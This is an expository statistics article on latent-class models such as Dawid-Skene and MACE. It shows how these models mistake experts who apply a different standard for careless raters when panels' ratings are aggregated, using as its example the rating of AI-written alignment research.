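# Telling Rater Competence from Rater Viewpoint in Latent-Class Models of Expert Ratings

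## Why expert raters disagree when there is no answer sheet

Latent-class models of expert ratings combine several people's ratings of the same items into one label or score per item when nobody knows the correct ratings. They treat the correct label as an unobserved category (the "latent class") and estimate it together with each rater's reliability. Because there are no correct answers to check against, the main evidence about a rater's reliability is how often that rater agrees with the others. This works well when the others' ratings are a good guide to the correct label, but badly when an expert disagrees with colleagues for reasons other than incompetence.

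Suppose an AI system writes a paper in alignment research, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. The paper claims that a new training method stops a language model from deceiving its users. A laboratory asks six experts whether this is a real advance. Their answers may matter well beyond this paper, because the laboratory can use them to train a reward model, which learns to predict how highly people would rate an output. The laboratory can then train another AI system to produce outputs with high predicted ratings.

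*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Proving a theorem is crisp because success is checkable and experts reliably agree. On a fuzzy task, such as deciding what a paper's results imply, "reasonable experts may disagree". Alignment research has many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot safely deploy a powerful system to see whether it misbehaves. They study stand-ins (honesty tests, weaker models, probes of a model's internals) and then judge how much the stand-ins prove. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment work that experiments or formal methods can check, and more worried about what he calls "conceptual alignment research".

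Experts who rate research do disagree, and by a lot. *IdeaScientist* (2026) compared two experts' scores for 50 AI-generated research proposals and found a correlation of 0.56. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) took 228 expert ratings of 98 research ideas, half of them AI-generated, and estimated their reliability at 0.415, where 1 would mean perfect repeatability (the 95% interval is wide, 0.113 to 0.605). When experts in *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) compared proposals in pairs, they were unanimous in only 5–12% of cases, and the study settled the rest by majority vote. Reviewers of papers in the Nature family of journals often don't even raise the same points: by the count in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a second human reviewer made the same criticism for about 26% of the first one's concerns. (Two reviewers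 with different complaints may still agree about the paper, so that figure probably overstates the conflict.)

These numbers measure how much experts disagree but don't identify the cause. The 0.56 correlation, for example, could come from mistakes or from different standards. Two experts who share a standard, and whose ratings each correlate with it at 0.75, will correlate with each other at about 0.56 (0.75 × 0.75) if their mistakes are unrelated. Two experts who make no mistakes, but whose standards correlate at 0.56, will produce the same figure. Hiring more raters would help if the cause is careless mistakes, but not if it is different standards.

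### Mistakes, strictness and different standards

One of the six experts says no to the deception paper because she misread a table, a mistake she would correct if she looked at it again. Two of her colleagues both judge papers by how large the effect is and whether it replicates, but one passes a paper after a single replication and the other wants three. They differ in strictness, so they would rank a stack of papers in the same order but require different amounts of evidence to pass one. Another expert thinks experiments on today's models prove little, and asks whether the argument would still hold for a system far more capable than the people overseeing it. He applies a different standard and would rank the whole stack differently.

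All three causes seem to appear in the closest real panel. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, had up to six experts rate critiques of arguments about AI safety, decision theory, ethics and related subjects, on scales from 0 to 1. Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques, and none of the critiques had a ground truth. On a test set of 52 critiques, the raters first worked without seeing each other's scores, then spent seven or eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. Some large gaps came from mistakes in judging by eye what share of a critique's claims were correct. Others came from different standards for how much detail a critique must give to count as a refutation, which looks like a difference in strictness. Still others came from different readings of the text, or from intuitions that one rater had and another lacked.

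Discussion reduced nearly all of the large gaps to 0.3 or less. Three remained: in one, each side still found the other's interpretation implausible; in another, the raters disagreed about how compelling a thought experiment was; and in the third, they disagreed about whether the original argument had already allowed for the objection. This is decent evidence that careful experts can resolve most of their disagreements through discussion. In one case, the raters came to largely agree on the strength of a critique while holding opposite views about whether its conclusion was correct. But these raters were collaborators working from a shared rubric, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have given different results. Raters from rival schools of alignment research would probably resolve fewer of their disagreements.

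Raters often make mistakes even when their views don't clash. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on disagreement among annotators (people who label data for machine learning), Xu and Jurgens (2026) cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts labels as errors when people give them for invalid reasons, such as sloppiness, misunderstood instructions or a technical fault in the interface.

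Two AI reviewers illustrate how raters can differ in strictness. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the models Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. Muse was harsher, with a mean overall score of 4.1 out of 10 against Gemini's 5.4. Yet both scored the papers much higher on correctness than on novelty, and higher on novelty than on generality and clarity. Adding a constant to one model's scores would remove most of the disagreement. However, on whether a reader could verify the results from the paper alone, the gap was 1.5 points on a five-point scale, about twice the largest gap on those other qualities. On coarse scales, strictness tends to produce near misses. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) describes ratings one category away from the true label as typically minor disagreements about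 a boundary.

A different standard is harder to recognise because it can look like strictness. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists calibrated together for 90 minutes and then rated alone, on eight five-point scales. Their intraclass correlation (roughly, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything under 0.40 is conventionally considered poor. It was lowest on "boundaries", a scale for how clearly a response marked the limits of what an AI can offer. On that scale, one psychiatrist gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that the most lenient psychiatrist scored as a 4.

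Interviews afterwards showed that the two raters disagreed because they applied different criteria, not because either was careless. The low scorer gave high marks only to responses that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The lenient rater was satisfied if a response did not pose as therapy and pointed towards professional help.

The low figures are uncertain because there were only three raters. They also mix differences in strictness with differences in standards, because this version of the intraclass correlation drops when one rater scores everyone lower. Scores on the two harm scales help a little to separate these. The psychiatrist who was toughest on boundaries gave the highest harm scores of the three. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as all-round severity, taking a high score to mean more harm, but their own description of the rubric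 makes 5 the best score on every scale. If that description is right, the same expert was the toughest on boundaries and the most lenient on harm, which a single level of strictness could not produce.

### Competence, viewpoint, school and answer key

Four terms distinguish these causes. An **answer key** is the set of labels a rater would give by applying their own standard without mistakes. A rater's **viewpoint** is the answer key they are applying. A **school** is a group of raters who share an answer key, whether or not that key is correct. **Competence** is how reliably a rater's ratings match their own school's answer key. For a yes/no label, it is the probability $p$ of a match, which statisticians often rescale to $c = 2p - 1$ so that a rater who flips a coin scores 0 and a flawless rater scores 1.

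Strictness needs a word of its own here. A strict expert and a lenient one give different yes/no answers, so on a literal reading they have different keys. But the keys are nested: the lenient expert passes everything that the strict one passes, and some more besides. The disagreements all run in one direction, and moving one cut-off turns one key into the other. It makes sense to put the two experts in the same school and treat strictness as a matter of calibration. Between two schools the disagreements can run both ways. (The boundaries scale shows that the line can blur, since a demand for an explicit disclaimer could pass for a very high cut-off.)

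A simple formula shows why the causes call for different treatment. Let expert $j$, who belongs to school $s$, give paper $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = k_s(i) + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where $k_s(i)$ is the score in the school's answer key, $b_j$ is the expert's leniency (negative for a strict expert) and $e_{ij}$ is a mistake that averages zero over many papers. Now average over $n$ experts. If their mistakes are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance that mistakes add to the average is $\sigma^2/n$, so mistakes wash out as the panel grows. Leniency leaves an offset. The offset is harmless if the same people rate every paper and unfair if they do not, and the laboratory can correct it by subtracting each expert's own mean, as long as the experts saw comparable papers.

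The answer keys do not wash out at all. If a share $\pi$ of the experts belongs to school A and the rest to school B, then a larger and larger panel drives the average towards

$$\pi\,k_A(i) + (1-\pi)\,k_B(i)$$

plus the average leniency. Say that 70% of the experts would give the deception paper an 8 and 30% would give it a 3. The average settles at 6.5, a score that no expert on the panel would defend, and it moves if the laboratory invites a different mix of people. Jafari and colleagues make the same complaint about averaging their psychiatrists. What the laboratory can do is report the two scores separately, or have somebody decide, openly, which standard the label should follow. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) builds a related choice into a diagnostic: it checks whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or structured differences between individuals, and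 uses the result to say when to aggregate labels, personalise them or model their whole distribution.

### Discounting a minority, or protecting an error

Treating a different standard as a mistake can lead a method to discard a competent expert's judgments. Suppose two schools of thought have answer keys that differ on four papers out of ten. A flawless expert from the smaller school will match the larger school's key on six papers, and so will a careless expert from the larger school who gets four wrong. A method that scores people by agreement with the majority gives both the same low mark, and then ignores the minority expert on the four papers where that expert had something to add. Xu and Jurgens also point out that on complex tasks the true experts may be outnumbered.

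Protecting the votes of every consistent group is no safer than following the consensus. Consistency is evidence that a group has an answer key, but the key may be wrong, because the members learned from the same teachers or find the same bad argument attractive. If a handful of raters reliably pass alignment papers that share one hidden flaw, protecting their votes trains the reward model to favor papers with that flaw. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light waves travel through, despite the lack of supporting evidence. The believers were consistent and in the majority, so either policy would have kept the aether, which physicists gave up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

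### Truth inference and perspectivism

Research on rater disagreement has largely split into two strands, each prone to one of these two risks. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) describe and criticize both in *NUTMEG*. Truth inference, which goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, assumes that each item has one correct label and treats departures from it as error, so it tends to lose the labels of groups that systematically disagree with the majority. Learning from disagreement trains on the raw ratings and treats variation as information, but it probably gives too much weight to mistakes and to people who label in bad faith. Behind this second strand is a broader outlook, perspectivism, which Xu and Jurgens trace through Aroyo and Welty's 2015 critique of the idea of a single truth to a formal statement by Cabitza and colleagues in 2023.

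Some data support the perspectivist case. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites work on two datasets of human preferences between AI outputs, where raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on majority labels for offensive and hateful posts and found them least confident on the posts that annotators disputed. They argue that these posts still carry usable signal, whereas earlier work had taken low confidence as a sign of mislabelling. On the posts that the majority-trained classifier found hard, a model that predicts each annotator separately was more confident about the minority's labels than about the majority's. Part of that reversal comes from how they selected the posts, because when there are only two labels,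 a classifier that gives the majority's label a low probability must give the minority's a high one. Anand and colleagues also acknowledge that some minority votes are just noise.

As of January 2026 the field was moving towards perspectivism. Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works and found that the prediction target had shifted from one consensus label to each annotator's label, then to the labels of groups, and lately to the full spread of answers. They separate systematic from random variation because models can learn only the systematic kind. They also report mixed evidence on whether knowing annotators' demographics helps, and they concede that throughout this literature, the disagreement in a dataset may blend real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. Much of this work deals with annotators who label short texts for things like toxicity, where a person's background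 is a plausible clue to viewpoint, but a laboratory with six alignment researchers may have no such clue.

The ratings form a table with a row for each paper, a column for each expert, and a yes or no in each cell. One expert's column often differs from the others. Can the table alone show whether that expert is careless, strict, or accurately following a different answer key?

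## How the Dawid-Skene model turns agreement into competence

The standard method for reading such a table comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* for patient records, where several doctors take the same patient's history and write down different answers, and no true answer is available to check them against. Their model estimates each doctor's error rates from the answers alone. Researchers now apply it to crowdsourced labels, competing classifiers and labels from language models.

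Given enough ratings from the six alignment experts, the model could usually identify a strict expert. It could not distinguish a careless expert from one who accurately applies a different standard, because it assumes each item has only one correct rating.

### One true label and one confusion matrix per rater

The model is a recipe for generating a table of ratings. Take $I$ papers, $J$ raters and $K$ possible labels. Each paper $i$ has a true label $z_i$, which nobody observes and which equals $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ (the prevalence of that label). Each rater $j$ then reports a label, and the chance of each report depends only on who the rater is and what the true label is:

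$$\theta_{jkl} = P(\text{rater } j \text{ reports } l \mid z_i = k)$$

These numbers make up the rater's confusion matrix, with a row for each true label and a column for each reported one. A flawless rater's matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With yes/no labels, two numbers determine the whole matrix. Sensitivity is the chance that the rater says yes when the truth is yes, and specificity is the chance that the rater says no when the truth is no.

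The model also assumes conditional independence: once the true label is fixed, one rater's mistake carries no information about another's. That makes the probability of a row of ratings a simple product. If $y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave paper $i$, the likelihood of the whole table is

$$L(\pi,\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^{I}\;\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j\,k\,y_{ij}}$$

The sum over $k$ includes every candidate label because the true one is unknown. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) calls the independence assumption debatable but adds that the model has proved very useful in practice.

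Independence is what allows agreement to count as evidence of competence. Suppose two raters match a balanced yes/no key with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)=\frac{1+c_1c_2}{2}$$

where $c = 2p-1$ is competence as before. Two raters at 0.85 agree on 74.5% of papers, and a coin-flipper agrees with anybody on 50%. If mistakes really are unrelated, raters can agree much more often than that only by tracking the same thing. The model takes that thing to be the truth.

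Once somebody has values for the prevalences and the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each true label. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work through a case where the result goes against the majority. Category 1 makes up 20% of items and category 2 the other 80%. Two raters report category 1 and a third reports category 2. The first two call genuine category 1 items by their right name 75% and 65% of the time, but they also give that label to 40% and 30% of category 2 items. The third rater misses category 1 only 10% of the time and gets category 2 right 80% of the time. The two candidates score

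$$0.2\times0.75\times0.65\times0.1=0.00975 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8\times0.4\times0.3\times0.8=0.0768$$

so category 1 has a probability of only 11%, despite its two votes out of three. Some of that comes from category 1 being rare. But with equal prevalences the figure would still be 34%, and the third rater would still win.

### Fitting the model with EM

If the laboratory knew the true labels, it could work out each confusion matrix by counting, and if it knew the confusion matrices, it could work out the labels with Bayes' rule. It knows neither, so the EM (expectation-maximisation) algorithm starts with a guess at the labels and then alternates between the two calculations.

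A common first guess is the majority vote. Write $w_{ik}$ for the current probability that paper $i$ has label $k$, so at the start $w_{ik}$ is 1 for the majority's label and 0 for the rest. The M-step (maximisation) treats these guesses as if they were correct and counts:

$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{I}\sum_i w_{ik},\qquad \theta_{jkl}=\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_{ij}=l}w_{ik}}{\sum_i w_{ik}}$$

In words, a rater's chance of reporting $l$ for papers of type $k$ is the share of the papers currently in type $k$ to which that rater gave an $l$. The E-step (expectation) then uses the new confusion matrices to revise the labels:

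$$w_{ik}=\frac{\pi_k\prod_j\theta_{j\,k\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m\pi_m\prod_j\theta_{j\,m\,y_{ij}}}$$

The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Each round raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, and Dawid and Skene describe the method as "slow but sure". But it may reach a local maximum instead of the highest one, so the first guess can matter.

The algorithm estimates labels from the raters' ratings, giving more weight to raters who more closely matched its previous estimates. It then compares each rater's ratings with the new labels.

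The Dawid-Skene model works well when the raters do share a key. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues tested it in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* on datasets with reference labels from experts. In one, 294 players of an online game had marked whether phrases in a text introduced something new or referred back to something already mentioned. Majority voting got 88% of the labels right, and the model got 94%. The model's estimates of the players' accuracy also correlated with their real accuracy at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for estimates based on majority voting. On two easier datasets, where majority voting was already right 94% and 99% of the time, the model did no better.

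### From accuracy to a voting weight

The effect on a minority is easiest to see in the one-coin model, where each rater has a single probability $p_j$ of being right, whatever the true label. Consider a yes/no paper. If it is truly a yes, rater $j$ votes yes with probability $p_j$; if it is truly a no, the same vote has probability $1-p_j$. A yes from this rater therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by $p_j/(1-p_j)$, and a no divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

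$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid\text{votes})}{P(\text{no}\mid\text{votes})}=\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_j v_j\,\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence of yes and $v_j$ is +1 for a yes vote and −1 for a no. So the model is a weighted vote, and the reliability weight of each rater is $\ln(p_j/(1-p_j))$.

The weight is zero for a rater with an accuracy of 0.50 and rises steeply as accuracy approaches 1. A rater at 0.90 has a weight of 2.20 and a rater at 0.99 has 4.60, enough to outvote two colleagues at 0.90. If the accuracies are right and the raters' mistakes are independent, no other weighting of the votes gets more labels right on average. But $p_j$ is the rater's accuracy measured against the labels the model infers, so it measures competence only if the rater was applying the key that those labels follow.

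### Ten raters from two schools

Suppose ten raters each judge many papers, yes or no. Seven belong to school A and three to school B. All ten are equally competent, in that each matches their own school's key with probability 0.85. The two keys agree on 60% of papers, and each contains as many yeses as noes, so the key correlation $r$ is 0.2.

EM starts from the majority vote. An A rater agrees with the majority on about 84% of papers and a B rater on about 62%, partly because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. These rates become the raters' estimated accuracies, so the next set of labels leans further towards school A. After the second round, the estimates are 85% for A raters and 58% for B raters, and the B estimate then settles at 57%.

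The fit has settled on A's key, and the B rater's score follows from the overlap. On the 60% of papers where the keys agree, a B rater matches A's key by being right. On the other 40%, a B rater matches it only by making a mistake:

$$0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.15=0.57$$

On the competence scale, the B rater's score falls from 0.70 to 0.14, which is 0.70 times the correlation of 0.2 between the two keys. The same multiplication holds for any pair of balanced yes/no keys. A careless A rater who matched A's key 57% of the time would also score 0.14.

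The weights are $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$ for an A rater and $\ln(0.57/0.43)=0.28$ for a B rater. Three B votes have a total weight of 0.85, about half that of one A vote.

Now take a paper on which school A is split, four against and three in favour, and all three B raters are in favour. A show of hands gives six to four for the paper. The weighted totals are

$$\text{against: } 4\times1.73=6.94 \qquad \text{for: } 3\times1.73+3\times0.28=6.05$$

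(using unrounded weights), and the model rejects it. It already does so in the second round of EM, when the B raters still have a weight of 0.47 each.

On this and every other paper, the panel of ten returns the label that the seven A raters would have returned alone. Their votes always leave a margin of at least one vote, worth 1.73, while the three B votes together are worth at most 0.85. The B raters change only the laboratory's confidence in the label, so on the split paper they lower the probability of a no from 85% to 71%.

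The model miscalculates even that change. The three B raters share a key, so on contested papers they depart from A's key together, which violates the assumption of conditional independence. When both keys are taken into account, three B votes in favour should add 0.40 to the log odds that the paper is a yes in A's key, rather than the model's 0.85. Those votes alone also make it more than 99% likely that the paper is a yes in B's key, but the model can't represent this because it has only one key.

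The discount is right if the laboratory wants school A's key and wrong if B's key is better, but the calculation would have produced it in either case because school A had seven members.

The size of the discount depends on how often the two keys agree. In the table, only the share of papers on which they agree varies. Every rater's competence stays at 0.85, and the labels follow A's key throughout.

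| Papers on which the keys agree | Key correlation $r$ | B rater's score | B rater's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0.43 | −0.28 |

Even at 80% overlap, a B rater has about half the influence of an equally competent A rater. At 50%, a B rater has none. At 40%, the weight is negative, so approval from school B counts as disapproval. The three votes in favour of the split paper would then count against it, and it would lose by 7.78 to 5.20.

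Negative weights make sense as statistics about A's key. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that a rater who always gives the wrong answer to a yes/no question is as informative as one who always gives the right answer, once the model reverses the votes. They call such raters adversarial and found none in their own data. A school with different standards could produce the same pattern without ill will, by liking the papers that the majority dislikes. If the laboratory used those labels to train a reward model, the considered approval of three competent experts would lower the reward.

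Some versions of the model rule this out. Shah, Balakrishnan and Wainwright (2016), in *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling*, assume that nobody does worse than chance on any question, because crowdworkers in earlier studies were at worst random. Under that assumption the B raters in the last row would have a weight of zero, which is less perverse than a negative weight but still discards everything they know.

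Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, study nearly the same arrangement and consider the discount desirable. Their minority is a "cartel" of classifiers that aim at a different target to pull the combined answer away from the truth. The covariance between an honest classifier and a cartel member again contains the product of the honest one's competence, the cartel member's competence at its own target, and the correlation between that target and the truth. When the target is unrelated to the truth and the cartel is small enough, their weighting method ignores the cartel entirely as the number of items grows. This is the right outcome for saboteurs, but the algebra doesn't depend on motives, so the method would ignore an honest school with an unrelated key in the same way.

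### Why strictness survives and a different standard does not

The one-coin model also unnecessarily penalizes raters who are merely strict, which the full confusion matrix avoids. Suppose a strict expert approves 60% of the papers that deserve approval and only 2% of those that don't. With the full matrix, a yes from her adds $\ln(0.60/0.02)=3.40$ to the log odds and a no subtracts $\ln(0.98/0.40)=0.90$, so her rare approvals count for much more than her frequent rejections. The one-coin model would average her two success rates, 0.60 and 0.98, to 0.79 and give both kinds of vote a weight of 1.32. Parisi and colleagues write the confusion-matrix rule as one weight per rater plus a constant that corrects for the rater's tendency to approve or reject.

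Skene took part in an early study of this kind, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), in which ten anaesthetists judged from data on 200 patients whether each patient was fit for an elective operation. The researchers used maximum likelihood to estimate each patient's "true" fitness category, which let them place every anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism relative to the consensus. They also used a separate agreement statistic to look for clusters of anaesthetists who agreed closely. The scale measures how strict each anaesthetist was, but it would not show whether one cluster focused on the heart and another on the lungs.

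The contrast is sharper with more than two labels. Suppose the laboratory asks whether each paper is weak, sound or major, and the three labels are equally common in A's key. One rater applies that key but marks papers one label lower, so major papers become sound, sound papers become weak, and weak papers stay weak. Another rater belongs to a school whose key is unrelated to A's. Neither makes any mistakes by their own standards. These are their confusion matrices against A's key.

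| Label in A's key | Strict rater reports weak / sound / major | Rival-school rater reports weak / sound / major |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 / 0 / 0 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ |
| Sound | 1 / 0 / 0 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ |
| Major | 0 / 1 / 0 | ⅓ / ⅓ / ⅓ |

Both raters match A's key on one paper in three, the rate expected from random guessing. But the strict rater's reports are still very informative. Whenever she reports "sound", the paper is major, and the model corrects for this. Her reports lose only the difference between weak and sound papers, because she rates both "weak". If the scale had a category below "weak", her reports would preserve that difference too.

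The rival-school rater's rows are identical, so his report is equally probable whatever the true label is, and it cancels out of Bayes' rule. Paun and colleagues show the same cancellation for a confessed spammer in the online game, who gave nearly every phrase the same label. That player's rows were also almost identical, though they put nearly all the weight on one label instead of spreading it evenly. An expert with an unrelated key therefore has the same effect on the result as a player who labels phrases without reading the question.

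The difference arises because the matrix lets the chance of a rater's report depend only on the paper's true label. The model can correct a departure that depends only on the label, such as rating one notch lower, because the matrix records it as a bias. But a departure that depends on some other feature, such as whether the argument would still hold for a much more capable AI system, varies among papers with the same label. The model averages over those papers to fit a single probability, so it treats the regular pattern as noise. In the ten-rater example, a B rater who approves a given paper with probability 0.85 or 0.15, depending on B's key, appears to approve A's good papers with probability 0.57.

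The confusion matrix can recover useful information even from outright mistakes. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an AI system for examining microscope slides, in which one component identifies the tissue. It reports that the EM fit recovered that component's main misreadings, including heart tissue read as muscle, without any correct labels. If the component reliably confuses two tissues, its output still narrows down the answer.

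Modeling items in more detail does not by itself fix the problem of a second standard. In *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) fault the Dawid-Skene model for leaving out item-level effects, and they add effects such as difficulty. That makes sense when some papers are harder to judge than others. But when two schools disagree, the contested papers would probably just look difficult, because accurate A raters and accurate B raters keep giving them different answers.

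### Variants that treat strictness as noise

A full confusion matrix needs a lot of data. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) counts $K(K-1)$ free parameters per rater. On a five-point scale that is 20 each, or 120 for the laboratory's six experts, who produce only 300 ratings if they each read 50 papers. Many people therefore use a simpler model, which often leaves out the parameters that keep a strict rater from being judged incompetent.

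In the one-coin model with $K$ labels, a rater is right with probability $p$ and otherwise picks each wrong label with equal probability. The weight becomes $\ln((K-1)p/(1-p))$. For the rater who marks a notch low, $p=1/3$ and $K=3$, so the weight is $\ln 1 = 0$. This rater's reports therefore have no effect on the result, even though they could be translated almost perfectly.

MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) is a popular alternative that Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, designed for online workers who maximise their pay by answering without reading. For each item, the model tosses a weighted coin for each rater. With probability $\theta_j$, the rater's trustworthiness, the rater copies the true label. Otherwise the rater is "spamming" and draws a label from a fixed personal distribution $\xi_j$ that ignores the item. The chance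 of reporting $l$ when the truth is $k$ is therefore

$$\theta_j\,\mathbf{1}[k=l]+(1-\theta_j)\,\xi_{jl}$$

where the indicator is 1 if the report is correct and 0 otherwise. That takes only $K$ free numbers per rater. Hovy and colleagues kept the model small on purpose, because a model with many parameters can pick up coincidental correlations. They acknowledge that it learns only those biases that have nothing to do with the correct label.

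A rater who is one notch strict has the other sort of bias. She never reports "major" for a major paper, so the formula can fit her only with $\theta_j=0$, which makes her a rater who always spams and favors the label "weak". This problem disappears with two labels, because $\theta_j$ then equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, and the spamming distribution can absorb her reluctance to say yes. (The strict expert above, with 60% and 98%, gets a trustworthiness of 0.58.) So MACE can represent strictness on a yes/no question but not on a scale with three or more levels, while the one-coin model cannot represent it on either.

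Neither model accounts for raters who apply a different standard. On the ten-rater panel, once the labels follow A's key, a B rater's trustworthiness is $0.57+0.57-1=0.14$. MACE thus treats an expert who reads every paper and is right by their own standards 85% of the time as someone who answers at random on 86% of papers. At 40% overlap the sum would be negative. Since a probability can't be negative, MACE sets it to zero and gives the B raters no weight instead of reversing their labels.

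Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on three real crowdsourcing tasks with reference labels, and its trust scores tracked workers' true accuracy better than raw agreement did. Scores from the best version of MACE had a correlation of about 0.9 with true accuracy on all three tasks, against 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement. In simulations with two or four labels, MACE needed fewer good annotators than majority voting to recover the truth. The bad annotators in those simulations either guessed at random or always gave the same label. None of them followed a rival key, which the study was not meant to test.

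### Where the fit starts

EM can reach different solutions from different starting points, so two laboratories with the same table could get different answers. Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 classifiers on 600 items, with 67 honest classifiers and a cartel of 33 whose target was unrelated to the truth. When EM started from the majority vote, it sometimes stopped at a solution with low accuracy. It did much better when it started from labels that their own method had computed from the covariances between classifiers. Every method failed once the cartel was large enough. The majority vote was an unusually poor starting point in this simulation because the honest classifiers were weak, some of them worse than chance.

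The starting point matters less when raters are strong and one group is much larger than the other. In the earlier example, seven A raters and three B raters use keys that agree on 60% of papers. If the laboratory starts EM from an error-free copy of B's key, the B raters begin with an estimated accuracy of 0.85 and the A raters with 0.57. But the seven A raters' small weights add up, so their estimated accuracy rises to 0.61, 0.66 and 0.72 over the next three rounds, and the fit ends up on A's key. Starting from B's key doesn't protect the minority here, because EM can move away from it.

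When a panel is evenly divided, the first guess determines the result. With five raters in each school, a fit that starts from A's key ends close to it, with A raters at about 0.85 and B raters at about 0.59. If the fit starts from B's key, the two figures are swapped. Both results fit the ratings equally well, but the laboratory would see only the one its starting point led to.

Researchers choose this starting point in different ways. *SkillAggregation* (2024) describes a version that draws each rater's initial accuracies at random between 0.5 and 1. Hovy and colleagues begin from random values, restart 100 times and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combines the labels of two language models and begins from 400 human annotations. Starting from human labels is sensible when everyone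 agrees on what the labels should be, but on a divided panel, the people who supply them could determine which school counts as competent.

Most of these choices also include the assumption that raters are better than chance. The model needs some such assumption because, as Shah and colleagues note, reversing every true label and replacing each accuracy $p$ with $1-p$ leaves the probability of every yes/no table unchanged. The usual remedy is to require that raters be right more than half the time on average. This is reasonable for most panels, but the support for it has to come from outside the ratings.

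## What the ratings can and cannot identify

A better starting point would fix some of the Dawid-Skene model's failures, and a second answer key might fix others, but neither helps if the ratings don't contain enough information to distinguish a careless expert from one applying another standard. Even if the laboratory could have its six experts rate an endless supply of papers, and so learn exactly how often each combination of yeses and noes occurs, its ability to tell the two apart would depend mostly on how many of the experts share the unusual standard.

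Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. When two settings of a model's parameters produce the same distribution of ratings, no algorithm can tell from the ratings which setting is correct, however many papers are rated. For that reason, *Identifiability of Parameters in Latent Structure Models with Many Observed Variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) treats identifiability as a prerequisite for estimation. Real panels rate only dozens of papers, so identifiability sets an upper limit on what a laboratory could learn from their ratings.

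Every latent-class model has the same ambiguity as the Dawid-Skene model. Swapping the labels throughout and adjusting the raters' accuracies to match does not change the predicted distribution of ratings. Allman and colleagues call this label swapping, and they consider a model identifiable if it has no other ambiguity.

Allman and colleagues also relax the definition to allow models that are identifiable except at unusual parameter values. For example, if two classes of paper have the same distribution of ratings, shifting prevalence from one class to the other doesn't change the distribution of the observed ratings. A model is "generically" identifiable if randomly chosen parameter values have probability zero of hitting such an exception. Allman and colleagues consider this good enough for most data analysis. It usually is, but a panel with two schools of thought can be one of the exceptions.

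### With one key, three raters are enough

Two raters are too few to determine how accurate each one is, even if they share a key. Suppose they agree on 74.5% of papers, with yeses and noes equally common. The same ratings could arise if both match the key 85% of the time, or if one always matches it and the other matches it 74.5% of the time.

A third rater settles it. Measure the agreement between raters $i$ and $j$ by $g_{ij}$, the share of papers on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. For raters with a common, balanced key this equals $c_ic_j$, the product of their competences. Three raters give three such products, and a little division isolates each competence:

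$$c_1^2=\frac{g_{12}\,g_{13}}{g_{23}}$$

If all three agreements are 0.49, either every rater has a competence of 0.7 or every rater has a competence of −0.7, which is the same solution with the labels swapped. The formula fails if one of the three is guessing, because two of the agreements are then zero and the laboratory again has only two useful raters.

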